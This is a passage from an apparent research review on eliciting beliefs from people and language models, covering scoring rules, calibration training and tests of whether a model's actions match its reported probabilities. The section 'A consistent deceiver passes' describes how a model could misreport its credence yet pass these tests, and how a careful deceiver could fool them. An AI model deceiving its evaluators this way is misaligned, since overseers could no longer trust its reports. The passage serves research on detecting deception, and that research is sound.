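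| Question | Can the experimenter pay for it without changing the main decision? |
|---|---|
| What will your opponent do, if you both move at once? | Yes |
| How much do you expect to earn? | Yes |
| How far do you expect to fall short of the best choice in hindsight? | Yes |
| How likely is your answer to this one question to be right? | Yes, with matching |
| How likely is your test score to be above a given cutoff? | No |
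| How many more answers did you get right in the second half than in the first? | Yes, if the reward for the report is small enough |

The cutoff question fails because the answers most likely to pass the cutoff can differ from the answers with the highest expected score. Pęski and Stewart imagine a test that asks the same four-option question four times. A student who gives four different answers is certain to get one right, so she can report with certainty that her score is above zero. But her expected earnings from the test are highest if she gives the most likely answer every time.

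The theory covers questions that ask for a single number. If the experimenter can ask for the subject's whole distribution over the possible states, she can calculate such numbers from it, and ordinary methods with random payment are enough. The theory also deals only with incentives, so a question that satisfies all its conditions could still change play by making the subject think harder.

### What separate contexts do for a language model

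A researcher can ask a model for its report in one fresh context and its action in another. Because neither context contains the other answer, the report can't influence the action, and the model can't invent a belief to justify a move it has already made. Separate contexts don't always prevent hedging, though. If the researcher mentions in the report prompt that the model earns $10 when the opponent cooperates, the model still has a reason to understate the probability of cooperation. The researcher can avoid this by leaving that payment out, or by asking the model to predict a game between two other players.

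The drawback is that the model reasons from scratch in each context. Its reasoning may focus on the opponent's reputation in one and on his temptation to defect in the other, much like that of Wolff and Folli's football fan. In the labeling experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with reasoning was consistent with its own report almost as often across separate conversations as within one, but the prompt contained the data, whereas predicting an opponent's behavior leaves more room for different lines of reasoning.

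Researchers can repeat both tasks to test whether differences in reasoning between runs are enough to explain a mismatch between a model's reports and its actions. Suppose 80 percent of a model's reports favor one of two actions, and it chooses that action in 80 percent of separate runs. Randomly paired reports and actions would agree only 68 percent of the time, even though both are consistent with the same spread of beliefs. If the model chose that action in only 50 percent of runs, the researchers would need another explanation.

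A model also allows a compromise that is impossible with people. The researcher has the model reason about the opponent once, without choosing an action or giving a numerical belief, and copies the reasoning into two new contexts. The researcher then asks for the belief report in one context and the action in the other. Both answers start from the same reasoning, and neither context contains the other answer or its payment.

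No published study seems to have tested directly whether language models hedge. A researcher could adapt the $10 example, telling the model that its opponent is drawn at random from 100 past players, 50 of whom cooperated. The model would choose from a table of payments, so that it couldn't simply copy the 50 percent. Four versions of the prompt would be needed:

| Payments in the prompt | Best report with square-root utility |
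|---|---|
| The prediction only | 0.50 |
| The prediction, plus $10 if the opponent cooperates | 0.41 |
| The prediction, plus $10 if the opponent defects | 0.59 |
| A coin toss between the prediction and $10 if the opponent cooperates | 0.50 |

A model that hedges should move its report in opposite directions in the two middle versions and return to 0.50 with the coin toss. If its report is low in all four versions, it may be pessimistic about opponents or misreading the table. If it still reports 0.41 with the coin toss, it is probably reacting to the mention of a stake in cooperation without taking into account that one payment can no longer offset a loss on the other.

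## Plain questions against incentives, in prompts and in training

When experimenters pay people based on the beliefs they report, people may hedge or misread the payoff table. An experimenter can avoid both problems by asking a plain question and paying a flat fee, a method economists call introspection. Several experiments with people have compared the two approaches. Language models need two comparisons, because a researcher can describe an incentive in a prompt or apply it during training.

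### Paid and unpaid reports from people

*Belief elicitation* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) compared plain questions with five paid methods, including the quadratic rule. Subjects played an ultimatum game with six possible splits of the money. Before the game ended, proposers reported how likely the responder was to accept each split, and responders reported how likely the proposer was to have offered each one.

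Paid and unpaid reports predicted the other side's behavior equally well and did equally well on a check of whether the probabilities of an event and its complement summed to 1. Paid reports were better at predicting the subjects' own behavior. In the working-paper version, *Belief Elicitation*, the five paid methods did not differ.

Payment may have made subjects more careful to report the beliefs they had acted on, which would not improve accuracy if many of those beliefs were wrong. But the link between reports and actions was weak. In *Experimental methods*, a review of such comparisons, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) note that even the paid reports predicted only around 30 percent of the proposers' choices. Picking one of the six splits at random would have matched about 17 percent.

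An experimenter who induces a belief can check reports of it directly. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized rule, the random-draw version of matching, and plain questions. Both paid methods took participants more time and effort than plain questions. The binarized rule also led to systematically larger errors, which fits the Pittsburgh finding that explaining its payoffs made reports worse. Matching reduced accuracy too, but by less. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people who found matching difficult often worked harder at it and became more accurate, but the binarized rule had no such effect.

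### When payment helps

Payment seems to help most when a task is tedious or difficult. Charness and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Massoni and coauthors in which subjects judged 100 times in a row which of two circles contained more dots, and rated their confidence each time. Some unpaid subjects left their confidence at the default of 75 percent. Subjects paid by matching gave reports closer to the predictions of a statistical model of perception. But subjects paid by the quadratic rule did worse than unpaid ones, and many of their reports were exactly 50 or 100 percent.

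In a 2021 experiment by Burfurd and Wilkening, subjects drew balls from one of two buckets and reported which bucket they thought it was. Matching and plain questions were equally accurate overall. Matching did better among people who were good at reasoning about probability, while plain questions did better when the draws were uninformative and the correct answer was therefore the starting probability.

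Incentives don't always increase effort, however. In another experiment by Sonnemans and Offerman, subjects could spin a wheel up to 20 times before guessing how much of it was blue. Paid and unpaid subjects soon spun it about equally often, and their average reports were almost identical.

Payment can also reduce noise, as it did in Ouagadougou, although it increased bias there. The evidence that payment corrects motivated answers is less encouraging. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control*, Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli found that subjects paid by matching overstated their beliefs about their own performance by 18 percent. Payment should discourage people from overstating their chance of a high score to look capable, but these subjects overstated it because they liked to bet on doing well, which a plain question doesn't let them do.

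Charness and colleagues find no reliable evidence that complex paid methods outperform plain questions overall. They expect simpler payments to work better, such as a fixed prize for guessing exactly how many of ten people will make a certain choice, but few studies have tested this.

Paying people mainly increases their effort and reduces noise in their answers. A researcher can get both benefits from a model without any incentive, by letting it reason for longer and by averaging its answers to a repeated question. Charness and colleagues also point out that most subjects can't follow the proof that honesty is their best strategy, so they have to take the experimenter's word for it. The exact scoring formula then hardly matters, and the same may be true of a prompt that combines a scoring rule with an assurance that honesty is the best strategy.

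### Betting with imaginary coins

Todasco (2025) tested a stated incentive in a small pilot, reported in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*. Six models answered 100 math and logic questions, such as whether 6,090,209 is a prime number. Three other models, versions of Grok, Mistral and Qwen, predicted whether each answer was right. In the control condition, they only predicted yes or no. In the betting condition, they started with 1,000,000 imaginary coins and also staked between 1 and 100,000 of them on each prediction, at even odds. Each of these three models completed three runs per condition. A run had four rounds of 25 questions, with the correct results shown after each of the first three rounds.

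The predictions were right 81.5 percent of the time with bets and 79.1 percent without (*p* = 0.089). If betting made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in eleven. The results by round suggest that the offer of coins did not in itself improve the predictions:

| Round | Without bets | With bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 75.3% |
| 2 | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 84.4% |
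| 4 | 82.3% | 87.2% |

The betting runs did worse in the first round, before the forecasters had received any feedback. If betting helped, it did so by changing how they used the feedback. Accuracy rose by 12.0 points between the first and last rounds with bets and by 2.9 points without (*p* = 0.011), but almost half of that difference comes from the betting runs' lower starting point.

The forecasters may mostly have been learning which of the six models were weak. Four of the models answered at least 90 percent of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22 and 38 percent. A forecaster who always bet on the first four and against the other two, without reading the questions, would have been right 86 percent of the time. The forecasters came closer to this rule in the betting runs than in the control runs, predicting success for the two weak models 31 percent of the time rather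 than 48 percent.

The clearest result concerns the size of the stakes.

| Coins staked | Predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 and up | 170 | 98.8% |

Timing explains part of this pattern. A forecaster's total stakes in a round could not exceed its coins, so the average stake in round 1 was at most 6,667. By the start of round 4, the forecasters had 4.3 million coins on average, and their predictions had improved. But timing alone can't explain the 98.8 percent, because predictions in the last round were right only 87.2 percent of the time on average. The stakes therefore carried information about confidence, though perhaps only about which models were strong.

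A stake is also hard to convert into a credence. At even odds, each coin staked on a prediction with credence *p* earns 2*p* − 1 coins on average. A forecaster that wants to maximize its average earnings from round 1 should stake about 100,000 coins on each of its ten surest predictions and one coin on each of the other 140. It should spread its stakes more evenly only if it dislikes risk, and the size of each stake then depends on how much it dislikes risk.

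Besides the coins, the two conditions gave the model different roles and goals. The control prompt described a careful forecaster who should make as many correct predictions as possible, while the betting prompt described an expert gambler who should end up with as many coins as possible. The control prompt also never asked for a confidence level, so the pilot can't show whether stakes are more informative than a plain request for a probability. A better test would give every run the same description and feedback, and ask for a probability in some runs and a stake in others.

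### Rewarding correct answers and accurate confidence

Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the model has no reason to express doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* in its answer and added a quadratic penalty:

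reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If the answer has a chance *p* of being correct, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model maximizes its expected score by reporting a confidence of *q* = *p*, which makes that score *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

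Without the reward for correctness, the model could do best by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, like the student with the multiple-choice question. With the student's credences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, the combined reward averages 0.16 for the most likely option and 0 for the wrong one. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the quadratic one, the wrong answer would again score higher, because the most likely option would average −0.27.

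Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table compares the results with those of training on correctness alone. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, with answers grouped by confidence.

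| Reward | Correct, trained task | Calibration error | Correct, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other tests, training on correctness alone made calibration worse, while the combined reward roughly halved the original error.

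Prompting reduced calibration error much less than training with the combined reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained on correctness to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

But a calibration error of 0.03 is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always reported a confidence of 0.62 and was right 62 percent of the time would have no calibration error at all. The average squared error of that model's confidence would be about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the trained model, so the trained model's confidence helped somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

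### Five rules with the same best report

Every strictly proper rule makes the true credence the best report. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of rule still matters in training, using GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained five versions on the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, showing the model only news from before a cutoff date. The model made eight forecasts for each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

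Three of the five rewards were the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules. The spherical rule pays *r*/√(*r*² + (1 − *r*)²) if the event occurs. The other two rewards weighted the thresholds of a price list unequally, with one emphasizing low thresholds and the other those near one half. The table shows how the models did on 965 new questions.

| Reward | Average squared error | Calibration error | Average answer length (tokens) |
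|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Quadratic | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Low thresholds | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Thresholds near one half | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

For comparison, always forecasting 28.5 percent, the share of events that occurred, would give an average squared error of 0.204. All five rewards improved the forecasts, but the resulting models differed in calibration and reasoned at very different lengths.

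Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the main comparison used one training run per rule. Turtel and colleagues also trained the model three times with the logarithmic rule and three times with the quadratic rule. The average squared errors were 0.1651 and 0.1662, a smaller gap than between most pairs of runs with the same rule. The rules differed more reliably in the kinds of error they produced. In a statistical analysis, the quadratic models' forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, while the logarithmic models' forecasts had less random noise and less bias. The quadratic rule may suit a researcher who averages many forecasts, because averaging removes noise.

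The rules can produce different models because training never reaches the theoretical optimum. Training compares a few forecasts at a time, and the rules weight these comparisons differently. Suppose an event occurs. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of 0.10 scores 0.15 points higher than one of 0.02, and a forecast of 0.58 scores 0.07 points higher than one of 0.50, so the first gap is about twice the second. Under the logarithmic rule, the gaps are 1.61 and 0.15, so the first is about eleven times the second. Training with the logarithmic rule therefore emphasizes avoiding forecasts that are far too low or far too high much more than training with the quadratic rule does.

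People also respond differently to these two rules. In a 2009 experiment by Palfrey and Wang, reviewed by Charness and colleagues, about 20 percent of participants reported a probability of 0 or 100 percent under the quadratic rule, compared with 2.5 percent under the logarithmic rule.

### Better reports without better choices

If a person's beliefs become more accurate, her decisions should improve too. Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's decisions improve when training makes its reports more accurate. They trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 − (*r* − *p*)², where *r* is the reported probability and *p* is the true one. The best report is the same as under the quadratic rule, because the reward equals that rule's average score plus *p*(1 − *p*), which doesn't depend on the report.

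Another version of the model was rewarded for choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, and a third was trained on an equal mix of reports and decisions. The tasks were to judge new cases from tables of past ones, forecast hail around Denver from weather descriptions, and judge from a clinical note whether a patient had a respiratory infection. All the cases came from known statistical models, so Sun and colleagues could calculate the correct probabilities.

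The table shows how much each kind of training changed total regret and belief loss when the model reported and decided in separate conversations. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Task | Trained on | Total regret | Belief loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Reports | −0.031 | −0.045 |
| | Decisions | −0.015 | −0.013 |
| | Both | −0.042 | −0.048 |
| Hail | Reports | −0.024 | −0.125 |
| | Decisions | −0.184 | −0.020 |
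| | Both | −0.159 | −0.136 |
| Patients | Reports | −0.025 | −0.079 |
| | Decisions | −0.180 | −0.035 |
| | Both | −0.153 | −0.069 |

The split was clearest in the hail task. Training on reports made the reports much more accurate but barely improved the decisions, while training on decisions did the reverse. The split was smaller for the tables, where about two-thirds of the improvement in belief loss carried over to the decisions.

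The model trained on hail reports could use its improved probabilities when it had already reported them in the same conversation. Its regret then fell by 0.111, compared with 0.024 when it was asked only for a decision, apparently because it did not work out the same probability first.

A second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed a similar split for the tables and the patients. Its hail results are hard to interpret because the belief question was the same in both formats, yet the measured change in belief loss was −0.466 in one and −0.053 in the other. More capable models may also connect reports and decisions better, as GPT-5.5 with reasoning did without such training.

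### Tracking outcomes and disclosing a belief

Paying a student for her report gives her a reason to disclose a credence she already has. Training may similarly teach a model to report an estimate that already guides its choices, or it may teach the model a new procedure for predicting outcomes from clues in the question, such as its topic or how many facts it requires. Both kinds of report earn the same reward if they are equally accurate.

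Damani and colleagues' results show that a good confidence report doesn't require special access to the model's own beliefs. They trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to read the answers of the model trained on correctness and predict which were right. On the trained task, its average squared error was 0.22, almost as low as the 0.21 of the model that reported its own confidence. On the other tests, the self-reports did better, at 0.21 compared with 0.27. The self-reporting model may have used information that an outside reader couldn't see. But Damani and colleagues also suggest that confidence training generalizes better when the model's accuracy is changing during it, which wouldn't require that access.

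The self-reports were also less consistent with each other on unfamiliar questions. When a model gives several different answers to a question with one correct answer, its confidence in them should add up to at most 1. The totals were close to 1 on the trained task but often higher on other tests. Together with the hail results, this suggests that at least part of what the models learned was a separate skill of producing accurate numbers.

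That skill is enough for someone who wants a weather forecast, but it can mislead someone who wants to know what a model believes, because the reward penalizes honest reports of mistaken beliefs. Suppose a model bets as if a certain kind of event had an 80 percent chance, when such events occur half the time. An honest report would be 80 percent. A student with the same mistaken belief would report 80 percent because she would expect that answer to earn the most, but a model trained on thousands of these events would learn to report 50 percent.

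A researcher could use mistakes like this to test what training has done, by measuring the model's choices with price lists before and after training and comparing both with its trained reports. If the reports and the choices both move to 0.5, training has probably corrected the belief. If the reports move to 0.5 but the choices stay at 0.8, the model has learned to predict outcomes without disclosing the credence that guides its choices. The researcher should also keep some of the mistaken topics out of training. If the model then reports 0.8 on those topics and still bets accordingly, training has taught it to disclose its beliefs, including the wrong ones.

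## Checking a reported belief without assuming what the model wants

Price lists can show whether a model's choices match its reports, but only if the model prefers a better chance of winning the prize offered in the prompt. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) proposed a test that doesn't need this assumption.

Some methods check a model's reported beliefs without offering a payment. They show the model many cases, such as descriptions of patients, and ask for a probability in one fresh context and a decision in another. Then they check whether any reasonable decision maker, whatever its goals, could have held the reported beliefs and made the same decisions. If none could, the model did not base its decisions on the beliefs it reported.

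### What counts as near-rational

People and models both choose somewhat randomly, so it would be too strict to require the best action every time. Yamin and colleagues allow any agent that sets its probabilities of taking each action, λₐ, to maximize

Σ λₐ · *U*ₐ(*p*) − *C*(λ),

where *U*ₐ(*p*) is the expected utility of action *a* at credence *p*, and *C* is a convex penalty that can make the agent spread its choices over several actions. One such penalty produces the smooth curve that researchers fit to price lists. Others describe agents who dislike some kinds of ambiguity, or who are reluctant to depart from a habit.

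The agent may want anything, as long as its utility depends only on the action and on whether the patient is ill, not on other details of the case. Without this restriction, a researcher could explain any behavior by supposing that the agent likes doing exactly what it does.

### The decision should add nothing to the report

Suppose a model reports a 30 percent chance of disease for each of 100 patients, and diagnoses disease in 40 and no disease in the other 60. The researcher then looks up which patients had the disease. The table shows two possible results.

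| Model's decision | Patients | Actually ill, model A | Actually ill, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 40 | 30% | 60% |
| No disease | 60 | 30% | 10% |

In both cases, 30 of the 100 patients are ill. Model A's decisions reveal nothing more about who they are. Model B's decisions separate the sick from the healthy among patients with the same reported probability, so the model used information that its report left out. The first condition rules this out:

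Pr(ill | report, decision) = Pr(ill | report).

The condition does not require accuracy. If 45 percent of the patients in both rows were ill, the model would be badly calibrated but would still pass. The condition also doesn't require the agent to maximize expected utility. Yamin and colleagues prove that it holds for agents who weight probabilities unevenly or are especially averse to losses.

A model can fail this test without hiding anything, though. If its reports for the same patient vary by ten percentage points from run to run, a decision from a separate run reflects a second assessment of the patient, so the report and decision together contain more information than the report alone. Averaging several reports for each patient would reduce this problem.

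### Decisions should move with the report

A model that reported random numbers and made random decisions would meet the first condition, because its decisions would carry no information at all. The second condition therefore requires decisions to change systematically with the report. With only two actions, the share of patients diagnosed with disease must keep moving in one direction:

| Reported probability | Diagnosed with disease, model C | Diagnosed with disease, model D |
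|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 90% |

Model C passes, but Model D fails because no fixed set of goals would make diagnosing the disease more attractive as its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3, less attractive at 0.5, and more attractive again at 0.7.

A third action complicates this. A sensible doctor who can decline to make a diagnosis will do so most often in the middle of the range, so the share of deferrals rises and then falls. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a value, *d*ₐ, for how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. If *q*ₐ(*p*) is the share of cases with report *p* in which the model takes action *a*, the average value must not fall as the report rises:

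Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) · *d*ₐ ≤ Σ *q*ₐ(*p*′) · *d*ₐ whenever *p* < *p*′.

The researcher doesn't know these values, so a program searches for any set that works. This makes the test lenient. A model would pass even if it diagnosed disease less often as its reported probability of disease rose, because an agent who wanted to be wrong would do the same.

Yamin and colleagues also prove that the two conditions are complete, meaning that if the data meet both, some near-rational agent with the reported beliefs would have produced the same data. A stricter test would need an assumption about what the model wants, or a different kind of evidence.

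### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. Two tasks used real health records and involved judging whether an adult had structural heart disease, and whether an adult had diabetes or prediabetes. The other two used probability models built by a pediatric expert and involved judging whether a child had a fever, and whether a crying infant had colic. In the decision prompt, the researchers asked whether the model could make a decision and which diagnosis it would give if it had to, without mentioning costs.

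All 16 pairs of model and task failed the first condition. To measure how badly they failed, the team trained a statistical program to predict the true outcome, first from the report alone and then from the report and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error of the predictions.

| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
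| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | about 30% | 15.2% |

For the three stronger models, the decision improved predictions by only about 5 or 6 percent on average, though by much more for heart disease. The improvement was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 pairs, so the claim that every pair failed depends on a separate estimate of the information shared between decisions and outcomes. Some of the zeros may also make the models look better than they are. A model that defers on every patient gets a perfect result, because a decision that never changes can't carry information.

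Recalibrating the reports to match the true frequencies did not help, because the condition depends on which patients receive the same report, not on the number reported.

On the second condition, 9 of the 16 pairs showed a clear increase at every step where decisions changed. Six, including all four models on diabetes, were consistent with the condition but showed no clear increase. Only Llama on fever violated it, slightly, with a score of −0.011 on a scale from −1 to 1. Llama also had the highest score, 0.266 on colic, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

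Yamin and colleagues separately checked whether the reports obeyed the rules of probability. If half of a group of patients smoke, and the chance of disease is 40 percent for smokers and 20 percent for the others, the chance for a patient whose smoking status is unknown should be 30 percent. The models usually broke such rules by much more than a statistical program trained on the true probabilities did. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check. A report can therefore summarize what guides a decision even if it is inconsistent with the model's other reports.

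### Announcing a squared-error score

The team also repeated the probability question with an incentive, telling the model that the squared difference between its estimate and the outcome would determine its score. The table compares the change in the reports with their ordinary variation, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Standard deviation of repeated plain reports | Typical difference between plain and scored reports |
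|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 |

Two independent reports typically differ by about 1.4 times their standard deviation, which is between 0.13 and 0.16 for the first three models. Their plain and scored reports differed by less than that, so there is no sign that the notice affected them. It did affect Llama, most strongly on diabetes, where the difference was 0.25 and the standard deviation only 0.04. These figures don't show whether Llama's reports became more accurate or moved toward one half.

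### Working out what the model wants

A researcher who accepts the reports as beliefs can use the decisions to infer the model's goals. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with the same models and tasks in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*. They estimated the penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained each model's decisions. Combined with the reported probabilities, these penalties matched 61 to 82 percent of the decisions, while the penalties that the models stated when asked matched only 24 to 58 percent. The comparison favors the fitted penalties because the team chose them to match the same decisions, but the lowest result for the stated penalties is also below the 33 percent expected from guessing at random among three actions.

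When the team put a model's reported probability into the decision prompt, the match rose to between 85 and 100 percent. The models also became more decisive, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. The number had changed how the models weighed the outcomes as well as what they knew about the patient, which is a good reason to keep the reported probability out of the decision prompt when testing it.

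### One number behind sixteen answers

The first condition treats a single report as the belief itself. Smolin and Wilder instead treat each answer as a noisy measurement of a hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1. Each case has its own *z*, and the reported probability scatters around it. For a yes-or-no decision, the log odds of "yes" are

*α* + *β* · ln[*z*/(1 − *z*)], with *β* above zero.

Each decision prompt has its own *α* and *β*, which are the same for every case. The model's decision threshold is the value of *z* at which it is equally likely to answer yes or no, which occurs when ln[*z*/(1 − *z*)] = −*α*/*β*.

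The cases, 500 in each domain, were patients who might need a test for kidney disease, players who might be the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Three of the 16 prompts asked for a probability, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for decisions. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers.

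For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They explained roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or more flexible curves, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

A single request for a numerical probability was nearly as useful as all the other prompts together. For the best models, it captured over 90 percent of the predictive power above chance, but it captured less for weaker models. The result is encouraging for researchers who can ask only one question.

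Smolin and Wilder also tested the first condition with *z* in place of a single report, and found that the decisions of capable models carried little information about the outcome beyond *z*. This fits the idea that noise in single reports caused some of the failures in the medical tasks, but it is weak evidence because they had inferred *z* partly from the decision they were testing.

Some of the noise comes from differences in the models' reasoning. In another experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned about each of 30 cases per domain five times, without committing to a number, and then gave five probabilities after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Reports and decisions also predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning.

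### The same decision in different words

A report can rank cases perfectly and still be on the wrong scale. Smolin and Wilder checked the scale by describing the same decision in three ways. A chooser who cares only about the average result should say yes to each of these when the chance of disease is above one third:

| Framing | What the prompt specifies |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% |
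| Costs | Missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient |
| Bet | Accepting gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not |

Smolin and Wilder tested four instructed probability thresholds, from 5 to 33.3 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra's actual thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three framings. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B followed the instructions less closely, and the thresholds of weaker models depended on the framing. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. Either risk aversion or a habit of declining bets could explain this difference. Smolin and Wilder conclude that weaker models can have degrees of belief that guide their answers without holding them as probabilities.

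The failures are worse in very small models. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* tested six of them with eight descriptions of the same costs, including insurance, trading and a sure payment. When the models answered without reasoning, a quarter to half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. The probabilities also moved by 16 to 24 percentage points, beyond ordinary variation, when the prompt mentioned payoffs. When they reasoned before answering, three of the larger models contradicted their stated probabilities in 5 to 8 percent of decisions.

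The same team then trained the models to keep their original probabilities and choose the best action given them. This helped with new topics, but models trained to answer without reasoning still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43 percent of cases when the payoffs took a form they had not seen in training. They had apparently learned to handle certain descriptions better than they had learned the general rule.

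Wording can change a model's choice even when the numbers stay the same. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) described the same safe option in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The models, which answered without reasoning, chose it more often when it was described as lives saved. Extra information narrowed the gap for most of them, but two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 percentage points. The study cites recent evidence that such wording has little effect on reasoning models.

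### A consistent deceiver passes

Suppose a model treats every patient whose chance of disease it puts above 40 percent, but always reports half its credence. The researcher sees it treat patients whose reported chance is above 20 percent. The model meets both conditions. Its decisions add no information to the reports, since doubling a report recovers the credence exactly, and treatment becomes more common as the report rises. The researcher would conclude that the model weights a missed case four times as heavily as a needless treatment, when the true ratio is one and a half.

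Stating the costs can expose this model. Suppose treatment is worthwhile when the probability is above one third. If the model has a credence of 0.5, reports 0.25 and chooses treatment, its decision contradicts its report. The nine-threshold lists would reveal the same contradiction. A more careful deceiver would decline treatment, so its decision would match its report. Yamin and colleagues accept this limit, describing a pass as closer to a failure to disprove the report than to proof that the model holds the belief. A pass also covers only the kinds of cases tested.

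Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why the problem is harder with models than with animals. An observer who knows that a dog wants food can infer from its movements where it believes the food is. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. In a conversation, a model's choice is also just text, so writing "accept the bet" is hardly more of an action than writing "60 percent". Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act in an environment, such as coding agents, whose actions can contradict their statements more clearly.

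A contradiction between a model's report and its action need not be deception, because the model may fail to use what it reported. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three such cases, in which a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway.

A skeptic can object that none of these tests establish belief, because they predict behavior without showing what produces it. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up a stored reply to every possible input. With the right replies, it would pass every test described here. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) makes a similar but less exotic point. Many different beliefs can lead to the same choice, so a model may choose as a rational agent would without having formed a belief, weighed the payoffs and then acted.

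Smith and colleagues reply, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one helps predict what it does. They add that Block's machine would need an impossibly large memory. Smolin and Wilder leave the philosophical question open, but note that their hidden number had to fit past answers and have a simple, rising relationship with every kind of answer. For the most capable models, it also predicted decisions in framings and domains that they had left out of the fitting.

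Their reply should satisfy someone who wants to predict a model's next decision. It is less reassuring to someone worried about deception, because the number a careful deceiver chooses to display is the one that best predicts its answers during testing.

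## Working out the best report and then giving another

A model's report can differ from its credence without any deception. Textbooks prove that honest reporting gives the best expected score under the quadratic rule, and a model trained on them can probably reproduce the proof, but it may still report a number other than its credence. It may also report honestly only because it recognizes the rule and remembers the conclusion. In that case, we can't infer from its honesty how it would respond to a rule that rewards something else.

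A model that responds to a scoring rule for the right reason needs three abilities, and it can have one without the others:

- **Deriving the best report.** If the prompt says that an event has a 70 percent chance, the model can work out which report earns the most.
- **Applying the result to its own credence.** The model can do the same when nobody tells it the chance and it has to use its own estimate.
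- **Handling an unfamiliar rule.** The model can do both when it can't recall the answer from a textbook.

### The right calculation and the wrong button

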